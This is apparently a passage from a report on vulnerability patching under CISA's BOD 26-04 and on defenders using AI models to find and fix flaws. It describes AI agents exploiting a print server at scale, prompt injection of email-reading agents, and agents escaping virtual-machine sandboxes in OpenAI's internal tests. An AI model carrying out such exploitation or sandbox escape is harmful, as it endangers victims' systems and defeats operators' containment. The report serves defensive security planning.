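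The same post describes an attack on a print-management server used by schools and offices. On 31 August one person set a few hundred AI agents to exploit two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents, which ran on a cheap open-weight model, built a test copy of the server, wrote the exploits and fetched a list of targets from an internet scanning service. They broke into the first real victim in under four hours, and the next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. If the fix came out with the disclosure, as it usually does, a school that installed it within three days was safe from this attack.

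Some attackers may not need the patch. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw secret, or under embargo, until they have a fix ready. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found an exploit before the public patch was available, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". That is one person's account, but something similar happened in October with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind up to 70% of websites. News of them leaked before the patch, and Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them four days before publication. The network company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes of the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*.

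Attacks take little effort to attempt, though, and most fail. The security company CrowdStrike reported on 23 October that it had seen no successful attack on the PHP flaws, because an exploit has to fit each target's version and supporting software (MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*). Ezra and Zhang report working attacks within three days. The two companies were watching different servers, so both accounts may be accurate.

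### How long attacks and repairs take

The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. Attacks began an average of three days after disclosure, and 71% of the exploitation it tracked started within a week, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). Attackers could exploit 34 of the flaws without a password or a mistake by a user. The Zero Day Clock, a live dashboard, shows an average of one day in 2026, down from a week in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026).

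Averages like these cover only the flaws that attackers used. They also tend to make attackers look faster than they are in the most recent year, because a flaw published in October 2026 but first used in March 2027 isn't in the data yet. The dashboard's forecast of one minute in 2027 extends a short trend very far. Three days is a more useful planning figure, as long as operators remember that the average includes many attacks on the first day.

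Repairs take far longer. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* put the median time to fix a flaw fully at 43 days. It also found that in 2025 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% the year before. In October the ratings company Moody's reported a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws (Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026)).

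The two medians probably differ because the companies studied different organisations and may count a repair differently. By either median, attacks begin well before the repair. If attacks on a flaw begin on day three and the repair comes on day 87, the system is open to attack for 84 days.

### The patch wave

The number of patches is growing too. Microsoft fixed 1,413 vulnerabilities in October 2026, more than it had ever fixed in a whole year, and another 1,093 in November (Selden, 2026, *The patch tsunami is here, and it's not someone else's problem*). Google counted 5,045 new vulnerabilities across all software in January and 10,740 in August. Its researchers found that AI is measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered.

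Attackers exploit very few software flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's finding that attackers had exploited 0.23% of the year's flaws by the end of August. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Google could count only observed attacks, and attackers may yet exploit some of the newer flaws.

The share is small, but unfortunately the total is growing fast. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two thirds in the monthly rate. The number it rates High Risk rose from 28 to 75. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 warns boards not to confuse the boom in AI-driven discovery with a boom in attacks, which he says "hasn't materialized", and points out that only 8% of the threat reports his company tracked describe AI as a working part of an attack.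 Beek is right that discovery has outpaced exploitation in absolute numbers, but a security team with 75 High Risk flaws instead of 28 still has more urgent work, whether people or AI wrote the exploits.

The UK's NCSC expects the wave because of what it calls technical debt, the backlog of old problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of sturdy products. It argues that skilled people with AI can now exploit this backlog at scale. It advises organisations to start by patching devices at the edge of the network, such as firewalls and remote-access servers, because anyone on the internet can reach them. They should then work inwards to cloud services and their own machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*. The agency also recommends automatic "hot" patching, which updates a program without stopping it.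 Larger organisations should also get assurance that their suppliers are ready, Computer Weekly reports.

### Four questions and a deadline

Patching the edge first is a good rule for a small company, but an organisation with 50,000 machines will have many flaws at the edge and needs a way to rank them. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 gives US federal agencies a more precise method. The directive it replaced gave agencies 14 days to fix a recent flaw in the KEV catalog and six months to fix an older one, wherever the flaw was. The new directive sets the deadline by the answers to four yes-or-no questions.

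- Is the system publicly exposed, meaning that untrusted people can reach it over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to triggering the flaw?
- Does the attacker gain total control of the software? A flaw that reliably reveals login details counts as total control, and one that merely lets an attacker crash a service counts as partial.

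CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for individual flaws, and each agency answers the first for each of its own systems. There are 16 possible combinations of answers. The deadlines below follow Appendix A of the directive, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out row by row. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws.

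| System and flaw | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, in KEV | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days |
| Not exposed, in KEV | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Exposed, not in KEV | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
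| Not exposed, not in KEV | 60 days | 60 days | Next system upgrade | Next system upgrade |

A flaw must be fixed within three days if at least three of the four answers are yes, as Federal News Network reported. A KEV flaw that gives an attacker total control gets 14 days if it is on an internal system and attackers cannot automate its exploitation. Tenable's summary wrongly applies the three-day deadline and forensic check to every KEV flaw that gives total control. A flaw that gives total control can wait for the next upgrade if the other three answers are no, although Tenable limits deferral to flaws that meet none of the four criteria.

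The forensic check is needed because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already in the system. CISA adds a flaw to the catalog after someone has exploited it, so some agencies may already have an intruder when they patch. Staff have to examine the system for signs of compromise within the same three days. A scan with the vendor's own tool may not be enough to tell whether a system was compromised. After attackers broke into Ivanti VPN devices (remote-access gateways) in October, CISA advised that confirming a compromise required analyzing network traffic and the device's memory, according to SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list*.

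The deadlines run in calendar days, so an agency that finds a flaw with a three-day deadline on Friday evening has the weekend to fix it. The countdown starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalog or when the agency finds it on one of its systems and reports it, whichever comes first. Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, which reprints the directive, shows that an agency can also meet a deadline by taking a system out of service. Attackers can start working on a flaw when it is disclosed, or sooner, so an agency that meets every deadline may still patch after an attack.

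### An exposed gateway and an internal tool

Suppose a federal agency runs an AI gateway, a server that passes employees' requests to several rented models and holds the agency's paid access keys. Employees use the gateway from home, so anyone on the internet can reach it. A researcher publishes a flaw that gives attackers total control of the gateway, and they can automate the whole attack. Google's researchers list a similar flaw in a real gateway, LiteLLM, that could let an attacker take over the machine and steal the keys.

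The agency also runs a tool on its internal network that staff use to build AI agents. A flaw in this tool also gives an attacker total control, but the attacker has to persuade a particular employee to open a particular file, so the attack cannot run automatically. Neither flaw is in the KEV catalog at the start.

| Flaw and circumstances | Exposed | In KEV | Automatable | Total control | Deadline |
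|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, at the start | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 days |
| Gateway, after CISA lists the flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days and forensic check |
| Gateway, off the internet, flaw not listed | No | No | Yes | Yes | 60 days |
| Gateway, off the internet, flaw listed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days and forensic check |
| Internal tool, at the start | No | No | No | Yes | Next system upgrade |
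| Internal tool, after CISA lists the flaw | No | Yes | No | Yes | 14 days |
| Internal tool, opened to outside contractors over the internet | Yes | No | No | Yes | 14 days |

Taking the gateway off the internet gives the agency 57 more days, but only if it does so before the flaw enters the catalog. After that, the short deadline still applies, and rightly so, because an attacker may have got in while the gateway was reachable. The deadline for the internal tool can drop from the next upgrade to two weeks because someone in another department opened a firewall port, and the agency has to know about that change the day it happens. In *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, DePinto and Wang note that questions such as whether a system is exposed look simple but are hard to answer across a large cloud network. They sell a product that answers these questions, but they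 are right about the difficulty.

AI agents also complicate the definition of exposure. An agent that reads incoming email may run on a server that no outsider can connect to, yet it processes text that outsiders write. If a crafted message can trigger a flaw in the agent's software, it is prudent to treat the server as exposed.

### Whether agencies can keep up

CISA tried the method on the flaws at one large, unnamed civilian agency. About 1% needed fixing within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, told Federal News Network that he hoped the directive would not mean extra work. He said CISA chose a three-day deadline over a 24-hour one because it thought agencies could meet it.

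Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog for CISA, welcomed the clearer rules but was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up a three-day pace today. Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks. CISA's trial measured how many flaws would be urgent at one agency, not how fast anyone fixed them, so it doesn't show whether agencies could keep that pace. The urgent 1% may also include the flaws that are hardest to fix, such as those in a remote-access server that everyone depends on, or in PHP inside a product that nobody on the staff knew contained it.

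Agencies also need the answers to the questions. *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* reports that CISA had published its automation and impact ratings for only 45.8% of recorded flaws when it issued the directive. The paper's author, Garrity, works for VulnCheck, a security company that sells the missing ratings. For flaws CISA has not rated, an agency has to make its own judgement or buy one, and that judgement can change the deadline. For example, CrowdStrike thought a universal exploit for the PHP flaws was unlikely. Until CISA listed the flaws, an agency that took this to mean attackers could not automate the attack would have had 14 days to fix an exposed server instead of three.

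Agencies have to meet the full set of deadlines from 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive. CISA has already set three-day deadlines for individual flaws. It listed the Ivanti flaw on 13 October with a deadline of 16 October, and the PHP flaws on 26 October with a deadline of 29 October. PHP's developers had released their fix on 21 October, so an agency that waited for the listing and used all its time would have patched eight days after anyone could read the fix. CISA must review the timelines every year and will report on agencies' progress, which should eventually provide data to test Beardsley's doubt.

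### Deferring small flaws or patching every day

By contrast, the Australian Signals Directorate's April notice told organisations to adopt a "patch every day mentality" and to consider applying every patch whatever its severity rating. The agency reasoned that attackers can chain minor flaws together, and that the people who rate severity may not keep pace with the people who find flaws.

The two invented flaws show how chaining works. An attacker who takes over the gateway on the second day is inside the agency's network and can reach the internal tool. The attacker reads the staff directory, sends an employee a convincing file from a trusted internal machine and gains control of the tool. The directive allowed the agency to leave that second flaw until the next upgrade, on the assumption that outsiders couldn't reach it. In *SSVC Just Got Teeth*, Securin objects that CISA's table scores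 one flaw at a time. Its example is a flaw in an exposed web server that combines with one in Windows' internal login system to give an attacker the whole network. Securin describes both as deferrable, which is a little unfair to the table because it never allows more than 60 days for an exposed flaw, though that still gives an attacker plenty of time.

In early October, somebody broke into a fully patched Ivanti device by combining three flaws, one to get past the login, one to run code and one to gain full privileges. This shows that attackers do chain flaws, but it is poor evidence for daily patching because the victim had already installed every available patch. The Australian agency's second reason has better support. More than half of recorded flaws have no rating, so sorting them by rating relies on incomplete information.

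Daily patching can also take less work than a team might expect from the number of flaws. Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update, so a team that installs October's update to fix one dangerous flaw also fixes the minor ones without extra work. Sorting the flaws first would take longer than installing the update.

CISA's best argument is that people's time is scarce. If attackers use one flaw in 431, a team that treats all flaws alike spends nearly all its effort on ones that nobody will attack. Verizon's figures suggest that organisations are already falling behind on the flaws that matter most, and requiring them to fix everything at once could make that worse. It would also mean more restarts and testing on systems where a person has to plan each one, such as a hospital's records server.

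The two agencies disagree less than they seem to. Federal agencies must fix each flaw "as quickly as possible" and treat the table as the latest permissible date, so an agency that patched daily would comply. The Australian agency asks organisations only to consider applying every update. Where updates install themselves, as on laptops, browsers and many hosted services, the Australian policy takes little effort and an operator should follow it. Where every update takes an evening's work and an outage, CISA's order of priority is better. Even there, an operator of AI agents has a reason to lean towards the Australian policy, because an attacker can use a hostile email to take control of an agent inside the network and then exploit internal flaws that the operator has put off patching.

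### Updates that break things

A patch replaces working code with less-tested code, which can cause a failure like CrowdStrike's in July 2024. Organisations traditionally guard against this by trying an update on test machines for a week or more. The Australian Signals Directorate now advises them to reconsider how long this testing should last, but doesn't give a figure.

Operators can shorten the testing window without dropping it. An operator with a three-day deadline could install the patch on a test copy of the system on the first evening, on one server in twenty the next morning, and on the rest that night if error rates stay normal. That leaves a day to fix machines where something went wrong. This works only if the operator has practised going back to the old version and somebody is watching the error rates. Patches for flaws that attackers aren't using can go more slowly, which is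 another reason to favour CISA's sorting.

Patching quickly carries another risk. Attackers sometimes publish a malicious release of a genuine component, and an operator that installs every release within minutes will be among the first victims. Waiting a day or two gives others time to report the problem. This delay is sensible for routine releases, but it makes very little sense when attackers are already exploiting the flaw that a release fixes.

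### Systems that nobody can patch

Some systems cannot be patched. The developer may have stopped supporting the product, as with PHP 8.1 and earlier, or a fix may not exist yet, as with one of the three Ivanti flaws. Other systems may be too important to stop, or so old that their operators are afraid to restart them.

CISA advised organisations that could not update PHP to take their PHP systems offline until they could. A web application firewall, which inspects incoming requests and blocks those that look like a known attack, might give some protection in the meantime, though an attacker who rewrites the request may get past it. The Australian agency tells organisations to remove or replace unsupported software, and suggests hosted cloud software from reputable suppliers, who then handle the patching. This is sensible advice for a small organisation, though it then has to trust the supplier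 to patch quickly.

Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, goes further and argues that organisations "can't patch their way out of AI". O'Brien wants them to assume that somebody will exploit a flaw and to measure how quickly they limit the damage, with or without a patch. Operators can set up most of the suggested measures before anyone finds the flaw, for example by allowing only approved programs to run and giving every agent the least privilege it needs.

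O'Brien's example supports the part of the slogan about preparing in advance. When AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September, the institute detected them after 19 minutes, began to respond 19 hours later and took another nine hours to contain them. Any defense that depended on people reacting was too slow, but denying the agents a permission they needed would have stopped them at once. Still, the schools with the vulnerable print server would have done better to install the update than to work on containment, and the slogan shouldn't discourage anyone from patching the systems they can.

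### Patching the AI software itself

An AI system includes a lot of ordinary software around the model, and much of it is young and changes quickly. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, reports 2,076 flaws in this software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in the last eight months. About half of the 2026 flaws were in frameworks for building and coordinating agents, such as Langflow and Flowise. Another 212 were in software that runs models or passes requests to them, and nearly a quarter of those came from interfaces that required no password or from servers that outsiders could trick into making requests for them.

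Attackers have used only a handful of these flaws so far, but the frameworks are popular with the people most likely to set something up for an experiment, forget it, and leave it unpatched. An operator's first job is therefore to list which AI components it runs, where they run, and who updates each one.

An operator that rents a model relies on the provider to patch the servers the model runs on. The operator often doesn't hear about these patches, since cloud companies often fix flaws without requesting a CVE number. It still has to patch the gateway, agent framework and tools on its own side. An operator that hosts an open-weight model has to patch the serving software too.

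### Replacing a model version

A model can't be patched the way software can. When a model follows a hidden instruction in an email, there is no faulty line of code to fix, and nobody can pick out the responsible parameters and correct only those. The provider has to train the model further and release a new version, and that training also changes its answers to many other requests.

A patch that rejects semicolons leaves the rest of the program unchanged, and a programmer can check it by running the old attack again. After a model update, the old attack may fail 99 times and succeed on the hundredth, or succeed with different wording. Vassilev notes that prompts that worked before an update may fail after it. Attacks that the old version resisted may also work on the new one, and the new version may refuse requests that employees make every day. CISA's table is of little help here because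 a flaw needs a CVE number to get a catalog entry and a deadline. A product that handles hostile text badly can have a number, but a model's general tendency to be fooled rarely does.

An operator should therefore treat a new version as a new component. It can pin the version it uses, so that the model doesn't change without warning, and run its own tests on both versions. The tests should include everyday tasks, requests the model should refuse and a collection of injection attempts, each run many times because the answers vary. The new version can then take a small share of the work while the old one remains available. The operator has to retest its permissions and sandboxes at the same time.

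All of this takes weeks, so it cannot stop an attack that is happening today. An operator that learns of a working prompt injection can first remove the permission the attack relies on, or filter the text the agent reads, and evaluate newer models later.

Providers usually retire old versions on their own schedule, so an operator that rents a model may lose its fallback while it is still testing the replacement. But once the provider has moved everyone to the new version, attackers have no out-of-date copies to look for. No provider can retire the copies of an open-weight model that others host, and an operator that hosts one has to find out for itself that a better version exists.

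## Using AI to find one's own flaws

A patch protects an organisation only after somebody has found the flaw and written the fix. Suppliers and outside researchers find and fix flaws in the software an operator buys, but few people other than attackers will look for them in the operator's own scripts, agent tools and cloud settings. The cyber agencies therefore suggest that organisations use AI models to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

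### What the agencies suggest

The Australian Signals Directorate gives the most detailed advice in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, its May guide for security chiefs. It says AI can scan source code and the files that configure cloud servers, look for insecure settings, find outdated components, and work out how an attacker might combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. In the agency's example, a developer adds a feature that stores user input without checking it. Conventional checks would probably pass the code because it works and breaks no obvious rule, but the AI tool reports that an attacker could store malicious data there.

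New Zealand's NCSC asks developers to consider how to use frontier models safely in code reviews, and to look for flaws in their open-source components as well as their own code before releasing an update.

The Australian agency also warns that finding vulnerabilities "does not, on its own, strengthen security", and that vendors' demonstrations don't show how well a tool will work in a customer's own environment. An operator can check this with little effort by running the tool on an old version of its software and counting how many of the since-fixed bugs the tool finds.

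### From a target to a tested fix

The search for flaws starts with a list of what the operator owns. A model can help by spotting unlisted machines in network traffic. The operator should first test code that outsiders can reach and that nobody else examines, such as a hastily written connector between an agent and the customer database. A person has to decide which systems the model may test, because parts of a hosted service belong to somebody else.

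Conventional scanners mostly search for known bad patterns. A language model can read the code, infer what the program should do, and try inputs that might make it do something else. Anthropic tested this on 21 old bugs in which a program broke a rule it was supposed to follow, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Anthropic gave the model the source code without the fix and counted a bug as found when the model submitted an input that made the faulty and fixed versions give different results. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 bugs by reviewing the code and none with AI-assisted fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs until something goes wrong.

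When the researchers told the model which rule each program had to obey, its code reviews found 20 of the 21 flaws. People who know what the software is for can therefore greatly improve a scan by writing down its rules, such as that a support agent may open only the record attached to its current ticket.

Somebody then has to confirm each finding, usually by building an input that triggers the flaw on an isolated copy of the system. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security research, flagged 2,308 potential flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. OpenAI reproduced about 1,726 of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. A person has to decide whether to investigate the remaining quarter further.

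The same bug can turn up several times under different descriptions, or somebody else may already have reported it. Anthropic's test also found 316 bugs the researchers weren't looking for, and the people who maintain the code had already fixed or knew about 189 of them. The researchers scanned old versions, so an operator scanning its current code should see a smaller share of bugs that are already known or fixed.

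Models are poor at ranking the severity of the flaws they find. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A model that reads one program may have no information about a firewall that shields it from the internet. An operator can rank flaws in its own systems with three of CISA's four questions, which cover whether the system is exposed, whether an attack can be automated, and how much control an attacker would gain. The fourth question, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, won't help because the catalog lists only published flaws.

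Models can also draft the fix. In OpenAI's Daybreak programme, agents trace a flaw through the code and propose a patch, which engineers review and test before merging, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). An agent can then repeat the original attack to see whether the patch blocks it.

A patch that blocks an attack may still break something else. The security company Trail of Bits studied more than 130 merged changes from Patch the Planet, a project it runs with OpenAI to fix open-source software. It found 21 regressions, or things that stopped working after a change, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). Sixteen affected how the software functioned, though none broke a security protection. Engineers had taken part in that process, so an operator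 that merges AI patches without review should expect more regressions.

If the flaw is in an open-source component, the operator should report it privately to the maintainers. Fixing only its own copy would leave everyone else exposed, and the next release might overwrite the fix. Researchers have traditionally given maintainers 90 days before publishing. From January 2027 Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, because other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, had already found the same critical flaw in PHP independently, Calif with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

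### How many findings are real

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has published the most data. Since April, Anthropic has given selected organisations, about 50 at first, access to its Mythos models to check their own software. It has also scanned open-source projects itself. Six outside security firms reproduce some of the open-source findings, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers.

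According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them directly from Anthropic without the independent check, and had patched 629 of the flaws.

The 94.2% covers only the sixth of the candidates that the firms reviewed, and Anthropic gave priority to serious ones. Findings also count as valid even if somebody had already reported the bug or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

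Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later publishes the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic has not rewritten the finding since, but not that the finding was correct or important. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Withholding the details of unpatched flaws is normal practice, but it means outsiders can check only part of the work.

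Garrity reviewed the ledger's 7,349 entries for VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Of these, 217 were marked "fixed", 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers and 193 had not yet been sent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Garrity says the result looks like "a staggering failure".

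Some of this criticism rests on misreadings. Garrity counts only 15 more flaws fixed between September and November because he uses the ledger's status label. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the dashboard's 629 fixes include the 217, along with fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. The dashboard showed 421 in Garrity's September post, so maintainers fixed about 208 flaws in that period. Garrity also reads a jump in duplicates, from two to 1,670 by his table, as a sign that other people were finding the bugs first. Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a match with another of its own findings.

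The larger complaint stands, since over the same two months Anthropic's models added 11,813 candidates.

Garrity also doubts that the flaws Anthropic found were as dangerous as advertised, and notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to the company. That is 0.45%, about twice the share Google found for all of this year's flaws, but two cases are too few to support a conclusion.

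In October Anthropic launched a free service that sends unreviewed findings to open-source projects that ask for them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, describes receiving 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. His team agreed that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it described.

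Whether this is a good result depends on what counts as a false positive. Four of the 45 reports (9%) described no real problem, but 40 (89%) did not describe a vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high-quality but says they use the word "vulnerability" far too readily, and that curl has recently raised its bar for low-severity flaws. An operator comparing scanners should ask which definition a vendor's false-positive rate uses.

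Anthropic's own check of its scanner's unreviewed output looks better. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that of 97 findings rated high or critical in 48 projects, 85 met the criteria for disclosure, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid. Curl is probably a harder test than most, because it is a small, heavily examined program and may have few serious flaws left.

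| Programme | Findings | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, open-source scans, to 2 November | 37,966 | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | 629 |
| OpenAI, Linux kernel, November | 2,308 | about 1,726 reproduced | not stated |
| Patch the Planet, 25 October | 1,995 | not stated | 466 patches accepted |
| Anthropic's scanner on curl, November | 45 | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 other bugs | about 30 |
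| Cornelißen's own small project | 120 | checked each before reporting | about 80% |

The programmes define a finding differently, but Cornelißen's project has the best repair record. He attributes this to checking each finding and attaching a demonstration before a maintainer sees the report. This work takes time and limits how many reports his team can send.

### Scanning one's own systems

Organisations can fix flaws much faster when they own the code. Customers using an Anthropic scanning tool on their own software patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). At about the same time, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic explains that companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The two figures also cover different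 mixes of severity.

AI companies also use AI to find flaws in their own systems. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called the number typical of what AI is finding across the industry, but didn't say how many of the issues were serious.

OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber on the infrastructure that trains its models. In controlled tests, agents combined several flaws to break out of isolated virtual machines and run code on the computers hosting them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. This was an obvious thing to test after the break-in at Hugging Face, and operators that rely on a sandbox should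 test it the same way.

The British government also uses frontier models on its own systems. Paul Chichester, director of operations at the UK's NCSC, said in June that they were finding vulnerabilities that "would have taken weeks or months to find" (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*). He gave no figures for flaws, false alarms or repairs, so we have his word that the method works but little evidence of how well.

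Few programmes publish their costs. OpenAI's Linux search cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), or about $700 for each flaw OpenAI reproduced and $1,270 for each of the 948 it could exploit. According to Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Max Justicz, a hobbyist security researcher, spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits. These sums probably leave out most of the labour of checking and repairing flaws, and a day of an engineer's time for each flaw could cost as much as finding it.

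### Why faster discovery is not enough

Suppose a company has 100 known flaws waiting for repair. All the numbers in this example are invented. Its staff find 20 more each week and repair 20, so the backlog stays level. The company then buys an AI scanner that finds 60 a week. If *d* is the number of confirmed new findings a week and *r* the number of repairs, the backlog *B* after *t* weeks is

*B*(*t*) = *B*(0) + (*d* − *r*)*t*.

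| Invented case | Found per week | Repaired per week | Weekly change | Backlog after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scanner | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Scanner only | 60 | 20 | +40 | 1,140 |
| Scanner and AI-drafted patches | 60 | 45 | +15 | 490 |
| Scanner, AI-drafted patches and more engineers | 60 | 65 | −5 | 0, from week 20 |

The scanner alone makes the software neither more dangerous nor safer. The extra 1,040 flaws were already in the code, an attacker can use a flaw whether or not it is on the company's list, and the company still repairs only 20 a week. The list would be very useful to an intruder, so the company has to guard it.

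Good ranking can make the scanner useful even if repairs don't speed up. Suppose the staff can repair 20 flaws a week and one flaw in ten is serious. Without the scanner, they find and repair two serious flaws a week. With it, they find 60 flaws, six of them serious. If they can recognise those six, they can repair them all and spend the other 14 repairs on lesser flaws. But suppose the scanner labels 55 of the 60 as serious, about the proportion Claude did in Garrity's comparison. If the staff choose 20 of those 55 at random, they will repair about two truly serious flaws in the first week, the same as without the scanner.

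Real projects have found flaws faster than people could fix them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's own work was limited by the number of people available to validate findings. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. In Patch the Planet, 1,316 of the 1,995 findings still had no patch in late October.

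There are signs that repairs can catch up. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", ITPro reported. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), OpenAI had sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate patches and was still working on other fixes, so more reports were on the way.

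A company can also shrink the backlog without writing patches. Deleting an unused feature removes every flaw in it, and taking a system off the internet makes its flaws less urgent. Chichester similarly said "We can't patch everything" and called for better system design. If these steps are not enough, the company should scan less code and fully repair what it scans, starting with code outsiders can reach.

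### Who gets the strongest models

A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their best ones. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners but not to the public. In August it put Mythos 5 inside its code-scanning product, where customers receive the model's findings but can't use it directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). OpenAI has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue is for general defence, and Daybreak Red lets approved customers do authorised attack research. Only selected Red customers have GPT-6 Cyber so far.

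The restrictions affect legitimate work. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a test of remote exploits, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all. A defender on the lower level may therefore get a list of suspected flaws but no help in proving which are real. Justicz thinks OpenAI has recently weakened Blue. He also got into the programme by uploading a photo of his driving licence, which suggests that the checks wouldn't stop a determined criminal. Fernholz reports that other security professionals complain that attackers can use open-weight models with the refusals removed.

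The Australian government told its agencies in advisory 001-2026 that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", iTnews reported. It wants them to start by securing their settings, reducing what attackers can reach and dealing with outdated systems, and it treats AI as a medium-term project.

Stronger models find more flaws. In Anthropic's test on 21 old bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement came from the newer models recalling many of the older bugs from their training data. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, they found zero, one and five respectively. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox, even though Mozilla had already hardened the browser with several generations of frontier models.

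Australia's advice is still right for most agencies. An agency that mainly runs other companies' software can't rewrite it, and benefits from the strongest models when its suppliers use them and it installs the resulting patches. An agency that writes its own software has more to gain, but it can start with generally available models. Justicz used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, in two hours. An organisation that is behind on fixing the flaws an ordinary model finds would gain little from a stronger one. The advice is least suitable for software like Firefox, where the easier flaws are mostly gone and capable attackers are looking for the rest. The same may be true of some government systems, such as those that handle tax or identity.

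### Defensive agents and the low-risk rule

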